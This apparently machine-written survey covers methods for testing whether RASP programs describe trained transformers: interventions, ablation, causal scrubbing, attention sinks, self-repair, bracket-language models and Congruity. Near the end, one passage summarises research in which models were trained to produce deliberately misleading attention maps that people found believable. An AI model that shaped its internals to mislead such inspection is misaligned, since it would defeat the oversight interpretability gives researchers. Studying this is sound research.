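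These tables cover only the direct path from the head to the output. The counting head sends the share it collects from § to a feed-forward network, so its token table could look meaningless even if the head worked perfectly. For heads beyond the first layer, $E$ must also include the effect of earlier heads. For example, $U\,W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}E$ describes tokens that a first-layer head collected and a second-layer head then passed on.

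Value swapping tests the head on particular inputs. The researcher runs the model on two strings, keeps the head's map from the first, and replaces the value vector at one position with a value vector from the second. The swap cannot affect this head's map, although it may change maps in later layers. The choice of the second string determines which kind of content the swap tests. Suppose a head with the map of `flip` processes "hey", so that position 0 attends to position 2. Before the swap, it would collect "y" if it reads tokens, "e" if it reads preceding tokens and 2 if it reads position numbers. Each of these swaps changes just one of the three:

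| Value inserted at position 2 | Head reads tokens | Head reads preceding tokens | Head reads position numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the "w" in "hew" | **w** | e | 2 |
| from the "y" in "hay" | y | **a** | 2 |
| from the "y" in "they" | y | e | **3** |

The last value comes from a longer string, so if that swap changes the output, the head might also be reading the string's length. Setting a value to zero, as in the experiments on the first token, is a cruder test because it can show that something at the position matters, but not whether it is the token, the position number or something an earlier layer added.

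Pruning can separate token and position content without matched strings. In the translation by Huang and colleagues, the output of a first-layer head combines the results of its token and position `aggregate` lines:

$$W_{OV}E\,v_{\text{tok}}+W_{OV}P\,v_{\text{pos}}$$

Here $v_{\text{tok}}$ is the attention-weighted average of the tokens' one-hot vectors, and $v_{\text{pos}}$ is the same average for the positions. The decompilation method can remove each average separately and check whether the model's answers change.

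Uniform attention gives different results when it aggregates tokens than when it aggregates positions. At the last position of "aab", $v_{\text{tok}}$ is 2/3 for "a" and 1/3 for "b", while $v_{\text{pos}}$ is 1/3 for each of the three positions. $v_{\text{tok}}$ contains the proportion of each letter, and $v_{\text{pos}}$ depends only on the length of the string. A head with a uniform map could therefore help find the most common letter or measure the length. Pruning can indicate which of these the model's answers depend on.

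The inputs used for pruning have to vary in the relevant property, such as length. If every string had the same length, $v_{\text{pos}}$ at the last position would be the same for all of them. Pruning would then replace it with a constant, since this would not change any answer, and the program would no longer use the length even if the model relied on it.

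## Testing whether later layers use what the head collects

A head can match its selector exactly, collect the values the program specifies, and still have no influence on the model's answer. Later layers may not use its output, or another head may supply the same information. The head may also put nearly all its attention on a first token whose value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

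*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports that two first-layer heads in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, had about equally concentrated attention. Removing one had a large effect on the predictions, while removing the other had almost none. To find out whether a head matters, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see how the output changes.

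### Four interventions on a two-step program

Double counting, also called double histogram, makes a good test case because its second step depends on the result of its first. With a BOS token, the program is:

```
count  = selector_width(same_tok)
first  = not has_prev
peers  = select(count, count, ==) and select(first, True, ==)
answer = selector_width(peers)
```

`has_prev` is true wherever `prev_copy` selects something, so `first` marks the first occurrence of each token. In the second layer, each position selects the first occurrences of tokens that occur as often as its own, and counts them. In "§abbbccd", the letters a, b, c and d occur 1, 3, 2 and 1 times, so the answers are 2, 1, 1 and 2.

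Suppose that a first-layer head has the map that `count` predicts. It passes on the weight on §, which is 1/2 for "a" and "d", 1/3 for "c" and 1/4 for "b". If the program is right, interventions on this head should have the following effects:

| Intervention | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| use the predicted map | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| copy the value vector of § to one "b" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
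| replace the output with its average everywhere | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| patch a count of 2 for "a" into the second head's queries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| patch it into the second head's keys | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| patch it into both | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Map replacement tests whether the selector describes the head's attention well enough for the rest of the model to give the same answers. If the answers change, the model may depend on something in the learned map that the selector leaves out. However, the answers will also stay the same if the rest of the model doesn't use the head's output. A deliberately wrong map can rule this out. If the row for "a" gives § a weight of 1/3, as though "a" occurred twice, the answers should change to those in the last row of the table.

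Replacing value vectors tests what information the head carries. If the value vector of § replaces the one at a single "b", every "b" collects 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which the feed-forward network should convert to a count of 1. Three letters then have that count. Using the value vector of another letter instead should change nothing. If something does change, the model is using token identities collected by the head, and the program has the wrong values or is missing some.

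Ablating the head's output tests whether the model needs the head. Researchers usually measure how far accuracy falls, but this program also predicts which wrong answers should appear. If every position receives the same vector, the feed-forward network computes the same count for every letter, so each position should count all four distinct letters. Other wrong answers would suggest that the head has further functions or that the second layer does not compare counts as the program does.

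The last three rows test whether the count reaches the step that the program names. The patched output comes from "§aabbbcd", where "a" occurs twice. The researcher passes it through the first feed-forward network and gives the result only to the queries or keys of the second-layer head. Patching the query makes "a" attend only to "c", the one letter that occurs twice in the original input. Patching the key makes "c" attend to "a", while "d" no longer does. If replacing the head's whole output has the predicted effect but these patches do not, the count reaches the answer by another route, and the program's second step is wrong.

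The double-counting model that Weiss and colleagues trained with attention supervision would suit these tests because its attention maps already resemble the predicted ones.

### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention sets part of a model to the value it would have on another input. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses these interventions to define when a program is an abstraction of a model. The researcher first matches the program's variables with parts of the model. The program is an abstraction if every interchange in the program produces the same output as the corresponding interchange in the model. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the two outputs match. In the example, the variable is `count` at position 1, and the expected answers are 2, 1, 2 and 1. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026)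 places activation patching and path patching in the same family of methods.

A single accuracy figure can hide a pattern in the failures. A program that is right for short strings and wrong for long ones may score the same as one that fails at random. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the results of interchanges between pairs of inputs to separate the inputs on which a hypothesis holds from those on which it fails.

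Causal scrubbing replaces a model's internal outputs with outputs from other inputs, chosen so that the replacements should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes it as a recursive procedure that intervenes on every connection in the network. For double counting, the counting head's output at "a" can be replaced with its output from any input whose letter at that position occurs exactly once, whichever letter it is. Anything that is not part of the program can be replaced using an unrelated input. The hypothesis passes if the model still performs well.

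A program can pass this test even if it describes a step that the model never uses. If the second layer doesn't use the counts, exchanging one count of 1 for another leaves the model's answers unchanged, as the program predicts. Exchanging different counts would expose the mistake, because the program predicts new answers but the model's answers stay the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, accordingly ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of these tests and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. Even full causal abstraction is not conclusive. Sun and Toneva describe alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model implements it.

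### Replacing heads with Python programs

Hayes and colleagues replaced attention maps on a large scale, using maps computed by Python programs instead of RASP selectors. They recorded the attention maps of every head in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. For each head, a language model received a summary of the maps and wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns an attention map. The model revised the function once after seeing examples of the function's best and worst predictions. This produced 1,664 programs for about $150. The functions could call software for grammatical analysis, so they could express rules that a selector over tokens and positions cannot.

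With the best program for each head, the mean intersection over union was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, had the poorest fit. For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program had been written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues did not make this comparison for Llama-3B.

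Next, they replaced the models' learned attention maps with the programs' maps, starting with the best-matched heads, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. When they replaced the maps of 25% of heads, the smallest average increase in perplexity they report is 16%. The text came from TinyStories, which they had also used to write the programs.

For comparison, they replaced the same heads with programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical rule for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5–10% of heads. Setting the heads' output to zero did less damage than the wrong programs, but in GPT-2 and Llama-3B it did more damage than the best-fitting programs at every level tested.

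In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs had effects indistinguishable from deleting them for roughly the first quarter of heads. The best-matched heads, which Hayes and colleagues took to be mostly attention sinks, were therefore largely removable, so the small loss in performance from replacing them is not evidence that the programs captured anything the model used. The same problem affects the researchers' finding that substituting programs with higher overlap harms performance less, since a head that does little can be replaced by any equally harmless program with little effect.

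The results on six question-answering benchmarks are also weaker evidence than they seem. Performance did not fall significantly until the researchers replaced more than 30–40% of heads with programs, which they take as evidence that programs can almost completely capture the function of that many heads. But deleting the heads gave nearly the same results until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each benchmark had 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and small differences would be hard to detect. Perplexity was more sensitive, since in GPT-2 it did differ between replacing heads with programs and deleting them.

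A more informative measure is how much of the damage from deletion a program prevents:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L$ is the model's loss. If deletion raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.5 and a program's map raises it only to 2.1, the recovery is 80%. When deletion has no effect, the denominator is zero, and that head can't provide evidence for the program in this test.

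### Heads that attend to the first token

A head with nothing to contribute often attends to the first token, whose value vector tends to be short. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), that token's keys attract attention much as a constant bias would. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this helps models avoid mixing too much information between positions. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a modified softmax whose weights can sum to less than one. This softmax reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%, which is consistent with heads having used much of that attention to do nothing.

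The same map can have a different function, however. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that suppress a head's output from sinks that broadcast a shared vector to many positions. If a head gives a sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention and its output has length at most $\delta$, the sink's value vector $v_s$ must satisfy

$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

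where $V$ is the length of the longest value vector. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.05 and $V=1$, the bound is about 0.11. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of ordinary length.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in transformers that process images, and tested them by changing the values:

| Change | Suppressing sink | Broadcasting sink |
|---|---|---|
| set its value to zero | little effect | large effect |
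| use its value from another image | little effect | fairly small effect |
| use the value of an ordinary position | large effect | large effect |
| remove the attention to it | large effect | large effect |

The second row suggests that the tested broadcasting heads mostly added a constant. Such a head would convey almost nothing about the input, even though it would match a selector for a fixed position and zeroing its output would hurt the model's performance. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs is a better test of whether the head carries information than zeroing it.

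These results may also explain why the wrong programs did more damage than deletion in the experiments by Hayes and colleagues. A wrong attention map makes an idle head collect ordinary value vectors and add them to the residual stream. The damage shows that the head must stay inactive, but not that the model needs information from it.

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with very high attention to BOS hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But when they removed the quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads with the most attention to BOS, average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

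Attention to the first token is an unreliable way to find idle heads. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 measures in 14 models by zeroing the heads that each measure selected for the current input. On average, they could zero about 12% of heads and keep MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original, but attention to the first token identified fewer than 5%. The best measure in eight models was the length of a head's output relative to the average for its layer. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, it identified 19.5% of heads, compared with 1.5% for first-token attention.

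A head may be idle on one input and active on another, so the researcher should measure its output on the task being studied, at positions where the selector selects at least one token. For example, a head that follows `prev_copy` attends to BOS whenever a token has no earlier copy, but it may be essential when there is one.

### When removing a head changes nothing

If ablating a head has no effect, the head may be irrelevant, or something else may compensate for its loss. The best-known example of compensation comes from a task in which GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three "name-mover" heads copy the name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the score difference between "Mary" and "John" by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.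 Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single heads in the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head. Suppose either head A or head B is enough to produce the right answer and head C does nothing. Removing only B or only C has no effect. Once A is gone, removing B destroys the answer, while removing C still has no effect. Their method therefore measures how much the effect of ablating each head grows after the main heads are removed. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead started by removing other groups of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups depended on which heads were missing.

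Compensation also occurs in other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and later feed-forward layers that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, the random disabling of units during training, which others had suspected of causing such compensation.

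Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text, though it was partial and varied greatly between tokens. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to layer normalization, which scales up what remains because removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector. They also observed informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. If so, null results are easier to interpret for the selectors that these heads follow.

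Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when a component fails. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main component's signal from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it no longer distinguished true from false, to −1, its value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

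$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A component that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 components they examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 components counteract the main signal even in the intact model, and do so less as the signal weakens. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task behaved the same way. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, although the tasks and measurements differ.

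On either account, a weak ablation effect can hide a real step. If a head raises the right answer's score by 1 and a later component lowers it by 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3. Duplicate heads can also hide a step. If two heads both compute `count`, the answers to "§abbbccd" should change to 4 only when both are removed. Before rejecting the program, the researcher should therefore ablate all the heads that match the selector at the same time.

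Restoring a head can also reveal redundancy. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares redundant components to an OR gate, which outputs true if either input is true. Corrupting one input leaves the output unchanged, but corrupting both and then restoring one recovers it. Restoration can therefore show that each component is sufficient even though neither is necessary.

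### Maps that the model never produces

Interventions can also mislead by giving later layers inputs they never normally receive. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation may produce activations that no input could cause, and they recommend freezing the normalization factors, patching individual paths, or avoiding zero ablation. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation always shrank the final normalization factor, while substituting the head's output from other text shrank it 91% of the time.

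Map replacement has a similar problem because predicted maps are sharper and more regular than learned ones. If a trained head puts 75% of its attention on the selected key and collects almost nothing from the others, the predicted map makes its output a third larger. Later layers may have adapted to the smaller output.

Replacing the head's learned attention with the predicted map can fail even if the selector is right. Suppose a trained counting head gives § slightly more attention than predicted, 0.40 when a letter occurs twice and 0.33 when it occurs three times, and the feed-forward network has learned to decode these numbers. The predicted map gives § a weight of 1/3 for a letter that occurs twice, which the network decodes as three occurrences.

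To separate this problem from a mistake in the selector, the researcher can use a learned map from another input. The strings "§abbbccd" and "§dcccaab" contain different letters in the same pattern of repetition, so `same_tok` selects the same positions in both. If the selector captures everything that matters about the head's attention, exchanging the two learned maps should leave the answers unchanged. If this exchange preserves the answers but the predicted map does not, the predicted weights are probably the wrong size, and the program's rule about which positions to select may still be right.

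## Different attention maps behind the same behaviour

If a head's attention map differs from the predicted one by more than softness or scale can explain, the candidate program does not describe that head correctly. The model may still solve the task by running a different program, as the one-layer sorting models trained by Weiss and colleagues apparently did.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) were more pessimistic after studying models trained on brackets. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, they argued that "myopic" methods, which examine one attention map or weight matrix at a time, cannot reveal a model's algorithm. They did not rule out methods that consider the whole network.

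### The stack-like map

A Dyck language contains all strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The depth at a position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The usual way to check such strings is with a stack, a list that grows with each opening bracket and loses its newest entry at each closing one. The newest entry is the last unmatched opening bracket, and it determines which closing bracket may come next. On "§()[()", the stack works as follows:

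| Position | Last unmatched opening bracket | Closing bracket that may follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1: ( | position 1 | ) |
| 2: ) | none | none |
| 3: [ | position 3 | ] |
| 4: ( | position 4 | ) |
| 5: ) | position 3 | ] |

In a stack-like map, each position puts all its attention on the position in the second column. Earlier researchers had seen such patterns in trained models and built transformers that use them, so it was natural to expect this map.

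### Why matching brackets must cancel

Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that such a model can be right at every length only if matching brackets cancel each other in the second layer.

Consider "[()" and "(()". The next closing bracket has to be "]" in the first string and ")" in the second. Now add $\beta$ more copies of "()" to the end of both. Let $v$ be what the second-layer head collects from the original string and $u$ what it collects from each extra pair, before softmax divides by the row's total. The model then normalizes the head's output to a fixed length:

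$$\frac{v+\beta u}{\lVert v+\beta u\rVert}$$

If $u$ is not zero, this approaches $u/\lVert u\rVert$ as $\beta$ grows, so the influence of the first bracket, which is part of $v$, fades and the model ends up making the same prediction for both strings.

Let $o$ and $c$ be the vectors that the second layer receives for the opening and closing bracket of a pair, and $q$ the vector at the query position. Then

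$$u=e^{s(q,o)}\,W_{OV}\,o+e^{s(q,c)}\,W_{OV}\,c$$

where $s$ is the attention score, and we ignore the mean that normalization subtracts. For $u$ to be zero, the two transformed values must point in opposite directions, and their lengths must make up for any difference in attention:

$$e^{s(q,o)-s(q,c)}=\frac{\lVert W_{OV}\,c\rVert}{\lVert W_{OV}\,o\rVert}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the query, so the left-hand side can't either. For any two closing brackets $q$ and $q'$ that leave at least one bracket open, this gives the balance condition:

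$$(q-q')^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,(o-c)=0$$

In words, the difference between the scores of a pair's opening and closing brackets must be the same for every such query.

The condition leaves much of the attention map unconstrained. A matched pair can receive most of a query's attention or almost none, and the amount can vary between pairs, because the pair contributes nothing either way. Uniform attention satisfies the condition automatically, since every score is zero.

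Wen and colleagues also proved that the condition is sufficient, given suitable first-layer vectors, value weights and feed-forward network. The sufficiency result requires the model to normalize the head's output before adding it to the residual stream. If the model normalizes after the addition, which they describe as the standard order in GPT models, the contribution of the unmatched brackets shrinks towards zero as the string grows.

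### Brackets with uniform attention

The uniform solution can itself be written as a RASP program. Run with a causal mask, it begins:

```
every  = select(True, True, ==)
start  = aggregate(every, indicator(tokens == "§"))
depth  = aggregate(every, step) / start
```

Here `step` is 1 at opening brackets, −1 at closing brackets and 0 at §. At the last position of "§()[()", the average of `step` is 1/6 and `start` is 1/6, so the depth is 1. Without §, the program could not distinguish "(" from "((", because the average of `step` is 1 in both.

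The second layer uses the same selector to find out which brackets are open:

```
square1 = aggregate(every, square_step1) / start
round1  = aggregate(every, round_step1) / start
```

`square_step1` is 1 at a "[" that raises the depth from 0 to 1, −1 at a "]" that lowers it from 1 to 0, and 0 elsewhere. `round_step1` does the same for round brackets, and every deeper level needs its own pair of lines. In the example, the first "(" and ")" cancel, so `round1` is 0 and `square1` is 1. An elementwise operation then looks up the current depth, finds an open square bracket there, and predicts "]".

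A transformer can learn to predict brackets in this or a similar way. When Wen and colleagues fixed all attention scores at zero and trained the rest of the network, accuracy exceeded 99%.

### The maps that training produced

To test whether ordinary training still favours the stack-like solution, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer and vectors of 50 numbers. The training strings had two bracket types, a maximum depth of four and fewer than 28 brackets. Every model predicted a final closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time, but most of the second-layer attention maps the researchers plotted were not stack-like.

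The maps also differed between random initializations. The next table gives the average squared Frobenius distance between two models' maps on "]](((())))", based on 40 initializations:

| Models | Average distance |
|---|---|
| ordinary, with position encodings | 2.20 |
| ordinary, without position encodings | 2.27 |
| first layer limited to type and depth | 0.24 |
| random maps, for comparison | 2.85 |

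The distance between two attention maps can exceed the random baseline. The baseline's rows are mostly diffuse, which keeps squared distances small, whereas the squared distance between two sharply focused maps of 16 brackets can reach 32. In a further experiment, models without position encodings were trained on strings that could break off at any point. Their average distance was 14.51, because some attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the first.

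These distances compare the models with one another, so they do not measure how far any model is from the stack-like map. The models with a restricted first layer had similar maps across initializations, but most of the maps that Wen and colleagues plotted for them were not stack-like, and the patterns changed with the learning rate and the choice of first-layer vectors. Agreement between initializations is therefore not evidence for the expected program.

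First-layer maps varied much less. In another set of models, with two or three layers, the average distance was at most 0.23 in the first layer and between 5 and 10 in the second. Wen and colleagues describe the first-layer attention in the three-layer models as close to uniform, which is what computing the depth requires. The stack-like program can also start by computing the depth, so the first-layer maps aren't evidence for one program over the other.

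Balance had some connection with performance on longer strings. Wen and colleagues measured how much a matched pair contributes to the head's output relative to a whole prefix, and tested models on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, around 16 times the training length. Among models with a restricted first layer, those that violated the balance condition more were less accurate. Violations fell and accuracy improved when training penalized any change in the predictions after nested pairs were placed in front of a string. For models trained on incomplete strings, the penalty still helped, but the correlation between balance and accuracy disappeared.

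They also found recognizable maps that did not explain the model's behaviour. A one-layer model trained to copy bracket strings token by token reached over 90% accuracy and seemed to attend only to closing brackets. Copying the current token requires no attention, because the residual stream at that position already contains the information the model needs.

### Programs extracted from bracket models

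Huang and colleagues extracted programs from three models trained on strings with a single type of bracket, writing "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. At each position, the model had to name every token that could come next. With a maximum depth of four, the program has four lines and one uniform `aggregate`, which computes the proportions of BOS, "a" and "b". An elementwise operation then applies three thresholds:

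| Next token | Allowed when |
|---|---|
| a | #a − #b < 4 · #BOS |
| b | #a > #b |
| end marker | #a = #b |

After BOS and four copies of "a", BOS makes up 1/5 of the tokens and "a" makes up 4/5. The difference between the proportions of "a" and "b" is exactly four times the proportion of BOS, so another "a" is not allowed.

The program for a maximum depth of two weights "a" and "b" unequally in its attention head and adds several corrections based on the current token. The program for depth twelve has one uniform head and another that favours BOS and also weights "a" and "b" unequally. Its second elementwise operation compensates for errors in the first. Both programs were 100% accurate after simplification. A model for depth three could not be decompiled because it depended on the original layer normalization.

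A model can compare counts even if its attention weights are unequal. If each "b" gets twice the weight of an "a", the feed-forward network only has to halve the share of "b" before comparing. Huang and colleagues relate these unequal weights to the unbalanced attention in the earlier study and note that they might eventually cause errors on longer strings, although the depth-two program made none up to length 150. Unequal weights can still satisfy the balance condition, which requires only that the ratio be the same for every query.

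### Uninterpretable, or compared with the wrong program?

Wen and colleagues defined an interpretable attention map as a stack-like one and described uniform attention as reflecting hardly any of the task's structure. In RASP, however, uniform attention is the simplest selector. If a bracket model attends uniformly, its attention will not match the stack-like selector, but the mismatch is due to the choice of program, not a lack of structure in the model.

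The case is less clear for the trained models whose maps were neither stack-like nor uniform. Much of their irregular attention may have gone to matched pairs of brackets whose contributions cancelled, in which case the uniform program would describe what the head computes even though it mispredicts the map. There may also be no short program that describes these models. The extracted programs do not show which explanation is right, because with one type of bracket a model needs to track only the depth, not which type is open.

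The number of bracket types may influence which solution a model learns. The bracket models that Friedman and colleagues tested with one-hot attention attended to the last unmatched opening bracket. A program that tracks every type at every level would need 200 separate totals for their 20 bracket types and ten levels, but only eight for two types and four levels. Training models on different numbers of bracket types would show whether this stack-like map appears as the number of totals grows.

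Random initialization can also lead to different programs for the same task. Huang and colleagues trained ten models to copy strings backwards and decompiled nine of them into four distinct programs. When two of these models had the same connections after pruning, the matrices in their programs had an average correlation of only 0.67. For sorting, all ten models had the same connections and the correlation was 0.96, although simplification produced two different programs. The chance that one candidate program will fit every trained model therefore depends on the task.

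### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers already disagreed in 2019 about whether different attention maps can support the same answer. They often used a model's attention weights to explain its output then. Jain and Wallace tested this practice on recurrent networks with an attention layer in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019).

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on how much the output changes when the word is removed. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review, attention did not correlate consistently with either. Next, they randomly shuffled the attention weights and recorded the change in the output. Finally, they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the learned ones while changing the output by no more than a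 small threshold $\epsilon$. Both methods found many alternative weights that gave similar outputs. Jain and Wallace argued that if very different weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights can hardly explain it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that an explanation need not be the only possible one. They also pointed out that the adversarial search changes a finished model's attention weights separately for each input, without showing that any model would produce those weights across a whole dataset. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) adds that, with so many possible weightings, it is unsurprising if several give the same prediction.

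Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that this method produced different attention on classification but not on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave both models' attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The original model's weights generally helped this network more, which suggests that they carried information about the task.

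*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* shows that models can also be deliberately trained to produce misleading attention maps. Its models learned to keep attention away from certain forbidden words, and people found the resulting maps more believable as explanations than those of the adversarial models.

Jain and Wallace established that different attention weights can produce the same output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this does not make the learned weights irrelevant. For a RASP comparison, the second result means that an alternative map for a single input is not yet a rival hypothesis, because a rival program has to predict a map for every input. The bracket experiments are stronger evidence that maps can vary, because ordinary training produced the differences without an adversarial objective.

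### Deciding when two networks share an interpretation

If attention maps can differ for reasons that don't matter, researchers need another way to tell whether two models use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This test does not require knowing what the algorithm is.

Their test, called Congruity, first creates variants of each model by changing components that have no effect on its behaviour on the task. It then measures how well a linear transformation can convert one network's internal vectors into another's. In each of $n$ rounds, the test checks whether model 1 is at least as close to its own variant as to model 2, and whether model 2 is at least as close to its own variant as to model 1. If $s$ is the number of times the answer is yes, the score is

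$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If two models have the same interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so $s/n$ is about 1 and the score is near 1. If their interpretations differ, each is nearly always closer to its own variant, so $s/n$ approaches 2 and the score approaches 0.

To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built a transformer from each program and generated 100 variants of it, all at least 96% accurate. Scores between variants of the same program were high. Scores between different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and those between sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01.

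They also applied the test to language models completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one mechanism for this task and the Pythia models share another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, Pythia-160M scored unexpectedly high with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, and the researchers could only guess at the reason.

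For the bracket models, this suggests building one set of transformers from the stack-like program and another from the uniform program, then testing which set a trained model resembles. Intermediate scores would be hard to interpret, since different sorting programs scored 0.43. The method also relies on correctly identifying the components that don't matter. Sun and Toneva cite evidence that a circuit can fit several algorithms and that several circuits can fit the same algorithm, so even a high score would not prove that a particular program is the right description.

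### Testing rival programs against each other

Just as well-chosen inputs can separate rival selectors, interventions can separate rival programs that all solve the task. At the last position of "§()[()", the stack-like and uniform programs make these predictions about the map and about the next closing bracket:

| Test of the second-layer head | Stack-like program | Uniform program |
|---|---|---|
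| inspect the map | all weight on "[" | 1/6 on every position |
| force all attention onto "[" | ] | ] |
| force uniform attention | may change | ] |
| give the first ")" the value vector of a "]" at the same level | ] | ) |

The second row shows that map replacement can favour the wrong program. In a model that runs the uniform program, the matched pairs cancel and only the contribution of "[" remains. Putting all the attention on "[" produces a vector in the same direction, and normalization removes the difference in length. The stack-like map would therefore preserve the model's answer at this position even though the model does not use that map. Trying each program's predicted map in turn would reveal the problem, since a model that runs the uniform program should answer correctly with either.

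The last test changes a value vector at a position that the stack-like program ignores, so the change should have no effect if the model implements that program. In the uniform program, the new vector cancels "[" instead of the first "(", which leaves the round bracket open and changes the answer to ")". If a trained model spreads its attention unevenly, the new vector may not cancel "[" exactly, and its output could become uncertain instead of switching to ")". Either result would be evidence against the stack-like program. If the answer stays the same in many such strings, the model probably doesn't rely on cancellation, whatever its attention map looks like.
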